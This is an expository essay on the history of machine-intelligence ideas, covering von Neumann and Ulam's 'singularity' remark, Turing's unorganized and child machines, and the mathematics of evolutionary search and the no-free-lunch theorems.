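Von Neumann was right about automation, although he had only modest machines to judge from. The largest he mentioned contained up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and made a few errors a day or week. He described automation as better control of factories, supplies and plans, and did not discuss machines that think.

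Von Neumann offered the remark about carbon dioxide more as evidence that people could alter the climate than as a forecast, since a small change in how much sunlight the Earth retains has large effects. Modern records show about half as much warming by 1955 as he stated. He added that another fifteen degrees Fahrenheit would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. The warming since then is a better example of his main argument than anything he predicted, because burning fuel in one country changes the climate of every other, and no government can stop the warming alone.

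Deliberate control has advanced much less. Von Neumann proposed spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice so that it would absorb more sunlight and melt. He estimated that this would cost roughly as much as building a railway system. He thought the main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail, and that science would soon manage it. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed with a simple computer model that tiny differences in the starting conditions can grow until a detailed forecast is useless. Later work put the limit for forecasting individual weather systems at about two weeks. This unpredictability makes it hard to steer a storm or to tell afterwards what an intervention achieved.

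He was right that governments would use such techniques as weapons once they had them. American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to make enemy supply routes impassable. In 1977, countries agreed on a treaty that bans changing the environment for hostile purposes but does not restrict peaceful research.

### Ulam's sentence

Writers who credit von Neumann with the idea of a "singularity" rely on a single sentence in Ulam's memoir. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not mention machine intelligence.

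Ulam also put no quotation marks around the sentence, though he put them around other remarks of von Neumann's, including the one just before it. He gave no date and did not say who had used the word. On 30 December 1957, nearly eleven months after von Neumann's death, he sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, and warned that he had written it in haste. The draft already contained the sentence, almost word for word. Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word" (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

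In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/*x* has one at zero. It equals 10 when *x* is 0.1 and 1,000 when *x* is 0.001, and has no value at zero itself. Near an "essential singularity", a function neither settles towards a value nor simply grows towards infinity. For example, *e*^(1/*x*) is about 22,000 when *x* is 0.1 but about 0.00005 when *x* is −0.1. If Ulam meant the technical term, the point was that nobody can extrapolate past the singularity, not that progress becomes infinitely fast. He did like such metaphors, and on the next page he compared von Neumann's political forecasting to "analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond the region where mathematicians first defined it. But "essential" may just mean fundamental here.

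The 1955 essay is better evidence of what von Neumann thought, because he wrote it himself. It expresses the general idea of a singularity without using the word. He wrote that technological evolution was still accelerating, that the crisis would probably "develop far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980, and that nobody could say how it would end. He was more hopeful than Ulam's sentence suggests, because he thought the human species had an ability to come through such tests, "after varying amounts of trouble".

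Von Neumann expected accelerating technology to transform politics and daily life. He probably discussed this with Ulam as a kind of singularity, though the word may have been Ulam's. Neither text supports the claim that he predicted an intelligence explosion or gave a date for machines to overtake people. He studied automata that build more complex automata, but he did not discuss that work in the essay.

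### How the word became attached to AI

In his 1993 paper, *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the upheaval that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence but noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He agreed with von Neumann about bans, arguing that automation gives such a competitive advantage that forbidding it merely lets someone else develop it first.

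In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) quoted the sentence less carefully, presenting it as von Neumann's own words and cutting the phrase about changes in human life, which left technology as the only subject. He called it the first reference to the Singularity as a break in human history, and went straight on to Good's intelligence explosion. He also took it as a statement about exponential growth. But an exponential curve has no singularity because, as Kurzweil acknowledged, something that doubles every year is still finite in every year.

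Other retellings have added plain errors. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) paraphrased Ulam's sentence as the notion that progress may become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid". Socrates (2025), in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, presents a very similar phrase as von Neumann's "own working definition" without giving a source. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological Singularity* dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, the year after he died.

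By 2026, leaders of AI companies were applying the word "singularity" to the present. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". Riemer and Peter disagreed with Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026).

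Whether the singularity has arrived depends on how it is defined. Vinge's definition requires intelligence greater than human, which AI systems of late 2026 show at some tasks and not at others. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, which ran von Neumann's essay in 1955, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. Their view is closer to Ulam's sentence, because it doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything, but it names AI as the cause, which neither Ulam nor von Neumann did.

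## Turing's child machine

Good's intelligence explosion can start only after people have built a machine that designs machines well. Turing worked on the earlier problem of how to create an intelligent machine, and he planned to build a simple one and teach it. He first described this plan in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in the summer of 1948. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed it as a "schoolboy essay", as Teuscher and Sanchez recount in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*. The report went unpublished until 1968, 14 years after Turing's death.

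### Networks wired at random

Turing started from the brain of an infant. He accepted that many parts of the brain are fixed circuits for jobs such as breathing, sneezing or following a moving object with the eyes. But he thought the brain's intellectual uses were too varied to come from fixed circuits. English and French speakers use different languages because they had different training, not because their brains grew differently. He concluded that the infant's cortex, the brain's outer layer, is an "unorganized machine", a largely random network that training can shape.

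Turing's simplest example was the A-type machine. It consists of identical units, each with two inputs that come from units chosen at random. Every unit has the value 0 or 1. At each tick of a central clock, it multiplies the previous values of its two inputs and subtracts the result from 1, so its new value is 0 only when both inputs were 1. This operation is called NAND, and enough NAND units with the right wiring can carry out any logical operation. Turing worked through a machine with five units.

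| Unit | Inputs come from | Moment 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Units 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Units 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Units 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Units 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Units 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At moment 1, units 2 and 5 both have the value 1, so at moment 2 unit 5 has the value 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Unit 3 takes its inputs from unit 4, which has the value 0, and unit 5, which has the value 1, so it changes to 1 − 0 × 1 = 1. The pattern at moment 6 is the same as at moment 4, so the machine alternates between two patterns from moment 4 on.

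Every A-type machine eventually repeats itself if nobody interferes, because it has a limited number of patterns (32 for five units) and each pattern determines the next. Turing wanted to know more about this behaviour but had only pencil and paper. Bull, Holley and colleagues (2012) simulated 100 random networks at each of several sizes in *Toward Turing's A-type Unorganised Machines in an Unconventional Substrate*. The networks typically settled down after about 15 moments, and in the largest ones every unit then changed its value at every moment.

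An A-type machine cannot learn, because its wiring is fixed. Turing's B-type machine adds a switch, made of three more units, to every connection. In one setting, the switch changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. In another, it always sends 1, which in effect cuts the connection, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. A teacher could organize the network by changing the switches. Turing claimed that a B-type machine with enough units could do any required job this way and even become a universal machine, but he left out the proof.

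The claim is wrong, as Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) noticed in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*. If the original signals are *a* and *b*, the switches turn them into 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, and the unit gives 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). This equals 1 whenever *a* or *b* is 1. With one connection cut, the unit copies the other signal, and with both cut it always gives 0. Changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0 in any of these cases, so the network cannot even perform "not".

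The flaw is easy to repair. Copeland and Proudfoot put two switches in a row on each connection, Teuscher and Sanchez add a single reversing unit, and Webster, in *Unorganized machines and the brain*, leaves some connections without switches. Turing also had no method for finding the right settings, which was a more serious problem. A network of 100 units has 200 connections, and if each is on or off, there are about 10^60 combinations. Turing hoped to program "teaching policies" into a computer and let it train the network, while he checked on it now and then like an "inspector of schools". Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small trainable network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954, the year Turing died.

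### Pleasure and pain

Turing thought that children learn largely from rewards and punishments, so he also designed a machine that a teacher could train with only two signals, pleasure and pain. This P-type machine follows a table, like his machines of 1936, and is not a network. The table gives an action and a next state for each state, but much of it is blank at the start. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified example with five states and two actions, A and B.

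| State | Action | Next state if the entry is 0 | Next state if the entry is 1 | Entry at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | Blank |
| 2 | B | 4 | 5 | 0, permanent |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 | 1, tentative |
| 4 | A | 3 | 4 | Blank |
| 5 | B | 5 | 1 | 1, permanent |

Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It performs B and moves to state 4, where it performs A and finds a blank. It picks 0 or 1 at random and writes the choice in the table as a tentative entry. If it picks 0, it moves to state 3, performs B and returns to state 2, so it repeats B, A, B. The teacher can keep this behaviour by giving the pleasure signal, which makes all tentative entries permanent, or reject it by giving the pain signal, which cancels them all. After a pain signal, the machine chooses again when it next reaches those states. If it picks 1 in state 4 instead, it stays there and repeats A until the teacher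 gives the pain signal.

The signals are crude because each one affects every tentative entry at once. Pleasure makes the entry in state 3 permanent whether or not it helped produce the good behaviour. No later signal can undo this, so a teacher who rewards the machine too early can spoil it.

Turing nevertheless turned a P-type machine into a universal machine on paper, after giving it an external memory that it could read and change. He first kept the machine in continuous pain, so that no choice could last, and watched its actions for some thousands of moments until he had worked out how its states were connected. He then decided what each entry in its table should be. Finally, he let the machine wander at random, punishing wrong or irrelevant choices and rewarding right ones until the table was complete.

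He called this technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not much like teaching a child. He had in effect written a program and entered it through two buttons. In 1951 he warned that arranging a machine's experiences so that it builds itself into a form the teacher intended would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) links this warning to Lady Lovelace's objection, since such a machine still does only what someone planned. By that standard Turing's own experiment came close to cheating, but it showed that two signals are enough to organize a machine whose table starts nearly blank.

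### Sixty programmers or one child

By 1950 Turing had a practical argument for teaching a machine instead of writing its whole program by hand. In his paper that year, he guessed that a program would need no more than about a billion binary digits to play the imitation game well, about half of what he thought the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000), "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wrote that a faster method "seems desirable".

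Turing observed that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its experience outside education. Programmers could therefore write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he expected educating the program to take about as much work as bringing up a human child. If he was right on both points, a short program and perhaps twenty years of teaching would replace 3,000 years of programmers' work.

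Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules can still learn, because learning changes only less basic rules. In the P-type machine, for example, learning changes the entries in the table but not the rule about what pleasure and pain do.

### How little a reward can teach

Turing reported in 1950 that he had taught one child machine "a few things", but that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify this machine as a P-type. Turing also argued that rewards and punishments can be only part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, because each one is a single yes or no.

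Turing imagined a child who has to work out the text of "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart, by playing Twenty Questions and receiving a blow for every "no". The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters, counting spaces. Identifying each character from 26 letters and a space takes nearly five yes-or-no questions, so a child who couldn't guess letters from the meaning would need about 157 questions and receive nearly 80 blows for that line.

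The same limit applies to the billion digits of the adult program. A teacher who gave one reward or punishment a minute for twelve hours a day would convey about five million binary digits in twenty years, or 0.5% of the total. The rest would have to come from the initial program, from what the machine observed for itself, or from what Turing called "unemotional" channels. He proposed using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, then giving most of the instruction in that language.

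Turing thought a machine without legs or eyes could still learn this way, as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions. His example was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and learned language through touch. He also considered giving the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) traces this idea into robotics, where researchers hope to build a machine that can point, smile and recognise its carer's face as an infant does.

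Turing wrote that opinions could differ on how much to build into the child machine. It might be as simple as possible, or it might start with a complete system of logic. With such a system, it could store "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" as a fact and combine it with another fact, that everything the teacher says is true. It would then derive the order "Do your homework now" and start its homework. It would also need instructions about which logical step to try first, because logic permits a great many steps at each stage. Turing remarked that these choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though neither breaks the rules of logic.

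### Memory, and a teacher who cannot look inside

In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described how a child machine might use its experience. It would keep a chronological list of everything it had said or heard and every move it had made in its games. It would also keep "indexes of experiences", which might include an alphabetical list of words with the times they had occurred and a list of patterns of stones on a Go board. To make a choice, the machine would look up features of its present situation, find what it had done in similar situations and how that had turned out, and at first do whatever most of those cases favoured. Later it might record parts of its own internal state, and so begin to remember its thoughts.

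This design corrects a weakness of the P-type machine, in which a single signal settled every open choice. A machine with a record can discover that a move usually turned out well even if it once came just before a punishment. It could also learn that certain signs tend to come before pain. Turing expected that an angry expression from the schoolmaster would eventually work in place of the cane, so each real punishment would have more effect. He said much less about how the machine would identify similar situations. A single stone can decide a game of Go, so an index of the wrong features would lead to bad moves. He hoped the machine would invent better indexes over time, but he did not explain how.

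The schoolmaster in this scheme must not know in detail how the machine works. A mechanic may return the machine to an earlier condition if it goes wrong, but may not teach it. This separation would make it hard to cheat, because a teacher who cannot see the table cannot fill it in entry by entry, as Turing had done.

In 1950 Turing had already written that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". People who program ordinary calculations try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment, but a teacher can predict the pupil's behaviour only to some extent. Turing used this as a further answer to Lady Lovelace, because it is odd to say that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do if we don't know what it is doing. *Formal Raising* (2026) treats the remark as an early statement of a central difficulty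 with today's neural networks. Turing did not present it as a danger, but a teacher who sees only behaviour cannot easily tell whether a pupil has learned the lesson or found another way to give the right answers.

### What happened when others built the machines

Researchers began to study Turing's networks closely only in the 1990s. Teuscher and Sanchez trained a repaired B-type network of 100 units to sort twenty patterns of dots into X's and O's. They used an evolutionary search on a population of 50 networks, first varying the wiring for 200 generations and then varying only the switches. The best network learned to sort all the patterns. But they scored the networks on the same twenty patterns throughout, so the result does not show that the network could sort new patterns. In their wider experiments, networks of this kind solved only the simpler problems in a reasonable time.

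Orr and Martin (2011), in *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much such a search helps. They looked for slightly modified A-type networks that copy their inputs to their outputs unchanged. Testing random networks never produced a solution for five or more inputs, even after a billion attempts, while an evolutionary search found solutions for up to ten. Bull and colleagues instead let each network in a population copy parts of better ones, with occasional errors, and obtained networks that add two-digit binary numbers or pick out one of four signals on request. A small electronic circuit can do either task, and both are far from anything a child learns.

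Copeland and Proudfoot blame the switches for some of the difficulty. Training can change the strength of connections in later networks a little at a time, whereas a B-type connection is either on or off. Webster (2002), in *The WB-type network, unstable states and evolution*, objects that four on-off connections together can carry five levels, so Turing's networks can represent gradual values too. This is true, but Turing had no rule for deciding which way to change those values.

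The P-type machine did a little better as a learner. In *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, Rouly used it to control simulated mice that had to find food by smell, with relief from hunger as the pleasure signal. All 255 mice without a learning mechanism died, and only three of the 255 with one survived until Rouly stopped the program. Those three had learned to stay near the food instead of exploring. Rouly had also given the mice a library of ready-made behaviours to choose from, so they did not have to learn everything from scratch.

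### How blank is a child?

*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes that several authors have compared the child machine to John Locke's theory that the mind starts as a blank slate. One objection is that human infants do not start that way. Newborns turn to follow face-like patterns within hours of birth, and the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that children have too little evidence to learn grammar without inborn preparation. If much of an adult's ability depends on inherited structure, the child program may be nearly as hard to write as the adult one, and teaching would then save much less work than Turing hoped.

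In 1948 Turing allowed that the circuits for simple analysis of shapes and sounds are probably inborn. He added that a random network would not need a very complex set of genes. Webster makes a similar point, that DNA has too little room to specify the position and connections of every nerve cell. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two binary digits, and the resulting six billion digits are too few to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections.

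The genome can contain a great deal of mechanism without listing the brain's connections. Even a tenth of it comes to 600 million binary digits, more than half of what Turing allowed for the whole adult program. So the genome's size does not show that the child's mind is simple enough to program easily.

Teuscher and Sanchez also found that the initial wiring mattered at least as much as the later learning, which generally failed when the wiring was bad. But their networks were tiny, and language models acquire many adult abilities starting from random weights, although they need far more text than any child hears. So a learner can apparently manage with less inherited structure if it gets much more experience. This weakens the objection to the child machine, but it also undermines Turing's estimate that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

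Turing did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. He proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned, then trying another and keeping the better one. He compared this procedure to evolution.

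## Evolution as a search for programs

When Turing compared child machines with evolution, he drew on an idea from his 1948 report, that intellectual work consists mostly of searching. He treated evolution as one of several kinds of search.

### Programs as numbers

In the report, Turing considered problems of the form "find a number *n* such that …". This form covers much more than arithmetic because a stored program is a number, so finding a program for a certain calculation means finding a number with a certain property. Turing thought it safe to assume for the time being that all problems could take this form.

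The crudest way to find a program is to test those numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing estimated that the number of the desired program would normally lie between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000, making the program between a thousand and a million binary digits long. Even 2^1,000 has 302 decimal digits, so no machine could count up to it. He suggested instead giving the machine a system of logic and letting it work through possible proofs until it proved a theorem that contained the answer. This is still a search, but it may be far shorter.

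Turing called a search of this kind an intellectual search when a brain carries it out. He named two others: the "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, "the criterion being survival value", and the cultural search, in which a whole community looks for new techniques. Turing wrote that people who grow up in isolation develop little intellectual power, while others spend about twenty years absorbing the techniques of those around them and may then add a few discoveries and pass them on.

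Turing gave the genetical search only two sentences. In the second, he said that the remarkable success of this search supported to some extent the idea that intellectual activity is mainly search. He used evolution as evidence about thinking and did not propose running it on a computer.

### The experimenter in place of natural selection

In 1950 Turing made the comparison with evolution part of his plan for a child machine. He matched the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution.

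Turing hoped that an experimenter could work faster than evolution, partly because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages". A mutation that gives an organism 1% more offspring than its rivals takes about 700 generations to spread from one in a thousand members of the population to half of them. While the mutation is still rare, chance can easily eliminate it. An experimenter who sees that one machine learns better than another can discard the worse one the same day. This works best when the difference is large. If one machine answers 50% of questions correctly and another 51%, the experimenter has to ask each one tens of thousands of questions to tell reliably which is better.

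The other reason, which Turing considered equally important, was that the experimenter need not wait for random mutations. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". This is the larger departure from Darwin's theory, in which mutations do not arise because the organism needs them. (Language models can now propose such reasoned changes.)

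The second advantage is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark that the teacher will often not know what goes on inside the machine. Turing expected the teacher to understand least in the later stages of education, so the experimenter might still understand the child program itself. But some of its weaknesses may appear only after years of teaching, when their causes are hardest to trace.

### Two readings of Turing

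On a strong reading, Turing claimed that evolving programs would produce human-level intelligence. Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1999) come close to this reading in *Genetic Programming*, where they present their method of evolving programs as a way to implement "Turing's third way to achieve machine intelligence". Webster and Fleming write in *Evolved Turing neural networks* that in 1948 Turing proposed training his B-type networks with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. They used one themselves to produce B-type networks that add single binary digits.

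On a weaker reading, Turing used evolution as an analogy for trial and improvement within a plan of teaching. Muehlenbein takes this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*. He divides Turing's plan into building a child brain and developing effective teaching methods, and mentions evolution only where he connects the two, because the experimenter has to teach each child machine to find out how good it is. William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming classes the passage in Turing as "interactive evolution", in which a person selects the best candidates.

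The texts favour the weaker reading. In 1948 Turing wanted to train the B-type networks by programmed teaching, not evolution, and he described the genetical search in a different part of the report, as something that nature does. In 1950 he set out the three identifications, added the two advantages and went straight back to education. He never said that random mutation and selection would be enough, and he counted it as an advantage that the experimenter did not need random mutation.

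Still, evolution was important to Turing's plan, which depended on changing the design of the child machine and keeping the improvements. Near the end of the paper he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He therefore expected a process resembling evolution to help produce human-level machines, with teaching supplying most of what the machine knew and a person guiding the changes.

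### Methods that resemble evolution

Several different procedures go by the name of evolution or trial and error, and Turing's plan combines two of them.

| Method | How the next candidate arises | What decides its fate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | In a fixed order or at random, whatever the earlier results were | A test for success |
| Hill climbing | By a change to the single best candidate so far | An automatic score |
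| Evolutionary search with a population | By changing or combining several fairly good candidates | An automatic score |
| Breeding by a human judge | By a change to a candidate that the judge liked | The judge's opinion |
| Learning within one lifetime | Experience alters the behaviour of the same individual | Rewards, punishments or errors |

Turing's trials of successive child machines are hill climbing with a human judge. The education of each machine is learning within one lifetime. Turing had been interested in such learning since at least November 1946, when he wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". Such a machine selects among its own actions without needing to change its original design. Organisms do not genetically inherit what their parents learned, so each generation has to learn it again. In Turing's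 plan, each new version of the child program likewise needs its own education before anyone can judge it.

An evolutionary search with a population needs no teacher or judge once it is running. Koza and Poli describe such a search over computer programs in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*.

1. A person chooses the parts from which the computer may build programs, such as numbers and arithmetical operations, and a way to calculate a program's fitness.
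2. The computer assembles a population of programs at random. This amounts to a blind search, and nearly all the programs are very bad.
3. It runs every program and calculates its fitness.
4. It picks parents by lot, with better odds for fitter programs. The best program may miss out and the worst may get through.
5. It makes new programs by copying a parent, by replacing a random part of one parent with new random material (mutation), or by swapping random parts of two parents (crossover).
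6. The new programs replace the old ones, and the computer returns to step 3 until a program is good enough or time runs out.

Koza and Poli's example is a search for a program that calculates *x*² + *x* + 1 for values of *x* from −1 to 1. One measure of error is the area between the program's curve and the correct one. Suppose the first population contains the programs *x* + 1, with an error of 0.67, and *x*² + 1, with an error of 1. Each contains part of the correct formula. If crossover swaps the whole of the first program with the 1 in the second, one of the offspring is *x*² + (*x* + 1), which is exactly right. The other is the constant 1, with an error of 1. Most swaps don't help, so the search relies on making many and keeping the few that do.

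The swap works because each part is a complete expression, so every offspring is a program that runs. Turing's programs were rows of digits. A single wrong digit could make the machine add the wrong number or jump to the wrong instruction, so a random mutation was much less likely to help.

Crossover can also greatly reduce the number of trials a search needs. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places. A search with a single parent and only mutation needs a number of trials that grows as *n*⁴, while one with crossover needs at most about *n*³ log *n*. Crossover helps because it can join a good route from A to B with a good route from B to C to make a route from A to C.

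### A hundred binary digits

The power of selection is easiest to calculate in a simple case, such as the search for a string of 100 binary digits that are all 1, where a string's fitness is the number of 1s in it. Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, analyse the simplest evolutionary search, which has one parent and one offspring at a time. The search starts with a random string. In each trial it copies the string, giving every digit a 1 in 100 chance of changing, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy has at least as many 1s. The table shows four trials with a string of eight digits.

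| Trial | Current string | Altered copy | Score of the copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01101001 (score 4) | 00101001 | 3 | Discard |
| 2 | 01101001 (score 4) | 01111001 | 5 | Keep |
| 3 | 01111001 (score 5) | 10111001 | 5 | Keep |
| 4 | 10111001 (score 5) | 10111011 | 6 | Keep |

There are 2^100 strings of 100 digits, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A blind search that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. The evolutionary search needs on average about *e* × *n* × ln *n* trials for *n* digits, where *e* is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 digits, that is about 1,250 trials. A more exact formula from Hwang and Witt, which subtracts 1.89*n* and adds some small terms, gives about 1,070.

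The logarithm appears because progress slows down. At the start about half the digits are wrong, so a random change has an even chance of hitting one of them. When only one wrong digit is left, a trial succeeds only if it changes that digit (a probability of 1 in 100) and leaves the other 99 alone (about 37%). This happens once in about 270 trials, so the last digit takes a quarter of the total time. The *e* in the formula comes from the 37%, which is close to 1/*e*.

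A search that changes exactly one digit per trial is faster still, taking about 450 trials. But it gets stuck on any problem where two digits must change together before the score improves. An experimenter who could see which digits were wrong would need only about 50 corrections, which shows how many trials Turing's reasoned mutations could save.

### When the score gives no hints

The speed of this search depends on how strings are scored. Suppose that only the perfect string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. The search then accepts every change and wanders at random until it reaches the perfect string. Doerr and Kelley's *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) derives the exact average, which is about 1.58 × 2^100 trials. Guessing at random takes 2^100 on average, so selection gives no advantage. The evolutionary search takes longer because in 37% of its trials no digit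 changes and it tests the same string again.

Between these extremes, the score can give more or less credit for partial success. The figures below, for 100 digits, follow from formulas by Hwang and Witt and by Doerr and Kelley.

| What the score counts | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| All the 1s | 1,070 |
| The 1s from the left, up to the first 0 | 8,600 |
| Blocks of 10 digits from the left that are all 1 | 200,000 |
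| Blocks of 20 digits from the left that are all 1 | 47 million |
| Only the perfect string | 2 × 10^30 |

Every row uses the same answer and the same mutations. The search takes more work when more digits must all be right before the score changes, because it has to find each such group without guidance from the score.

If the experimenter in Turing's plan only asked whether each machine passed the imitation game, nearly every early child machine would fail, and the experimenter could not tell which to keep. A human judge can notice that one failure is more promising than another, but human judging is slow. If scoring a program were as helpful as counting 1s, finding a program of a thousand digits, the shortest Turing considered in 1948, would take about 17,000 trials. At an hour each, that is more than eight years of full-time work. A program of a million digits would take about 36 million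 trials. Without reasoned mutations, Turing's method could have produced only very small programs.

The example is also unusually easy for evolution. Each digit contributes to the score separately, so correcting one always raises the score, whatever the others are. In a real program, whether an instruction helps usually depends on many others. And scoring by the number of correct digits requires already knowing the answer, which nobody does for an intelligent program.

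### Turing's puzzle

Turing also compared random with systematic search, using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, then 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random. The only answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81.

Counting up from 51 reaches 81 on the 31st attempt, and counting down from 199 takes 119 attempts. Trying the candidates in random order without repeats takes 75 attempts on average. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* quotes the formula for this average, which is (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) attempts when *k* of *N* candidates are solutions. Random picks with repeats take 149 attempts on average. It is faster to notice first that the answer has to be a perfect square, which leaves only seven candidates, of which 81 is the second.

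A random search has few advantages in this puzzle. Turing thought it would do better at finding a form of behaviour that satisfies a teacher, because many forms of behaviour would probably do. A random search needs no record of earlier attempts, and its occasional repeats matter little when there are several solutions. A systematic search may first have to get through "an enormous block without any solutions". If a thousand of a million candidates are solutions but all of them come at the end, a systematic search makes 999,001 attempts before it finds one, while a random search makes about a thousand on average, wherever the solutions are. Turing added that evolution also searches at random, and that it could not search systematically because there is no way to keep track of the combinations of genes already tried.

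His argument shows that randomness protects a search against trying candidates in an unlucky order. Randomness alone does not make a blind search practical, because that depends on the proportion of candidates that are solutions. If only a thousand of a program's billion binary digits had to have particular values for it to behave satisfactorily, there would be an astronomical number of satisfactory programs, but a random guess would find one only about once in 2^1,000 attempts. Randomness is much more useful when selection keeps partial successes.

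### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. A "problem" here is any assignment of scores to candidates, however disorderly. The theorem assumes finite numbers of candidates and possible scores, and it counts only trials of new candidates, not the computing time spent choosing them.

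A small case shows why it is true. There are four strings of two binary digits (00, 01, 10 and 11). If each scores either 0 or 1, there are 16 ways to assign the scores, and each is a different problem. If a search has tested 00 and 01, four of the 16 problems fit the results, whatever they were. The string 10 scores 1 in two of those four problems, and 11 also scores 1 in two. The results therefore give no reason to try one before the other, and no rule for choosing between them can help. The same reasoning applies to longer strings.

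Averaged across all problems, then, an evolutionary search does only as well as blind search, because its gains on some problems equal its losses on others. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that even a method that deliberately moves to worse neighbours does as well on average as one that moves to better ones. It is therefore wrong to claim that evolution is a good way to search whatever the problem.

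The theorems leave open whether evolution beats guesswork on the problems people care about. Igel and Toussaint state that the result holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates in any way always gives another problem in the set. The 100-digit problems in which one hidden string scores 1 and all others score 0 meet this condition, since shuffling only moves the hidden string. No method can therefore beat blind search on average across them. The problems in which the score counts how many digits match a hidden string do not meet the condition, because shuffling would give similar strings unrelated scores. An evolutionary search beats blind search on these problems by a factor of about 10^27.

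Igel and Toussaint argue that realistic problems are usually of the second kind, because a small change to a candidate rarely moves the score from one end of its range to the other. They also calculate that almost no set of problems chosen at random would meet the condition, but this is weaker evidence because nobody chooses problems at random. For candidates described by real numbers, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorems fail except in a few extreme cases. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because a digital computer stores each number with limited digits and so can represent only finitely many candidates.

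Wolpert agrees that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones, and describes the uniform average as a tool for proofs. But he says this fact alone does not favour any particular method. A method does well only if it suits the problems it is used on, and its supporters have to say what those problems have in common. Evolution can be very badly suited to a problem. Hwang and colleagues mention artificial problems in which the scores lead the search away from the answer, so the one-parent search needs on the order of *n*^*n* trials for a string of *n* binary digits. For 100 digits that is 10^200 trials, while testing every string takes about 10^30.

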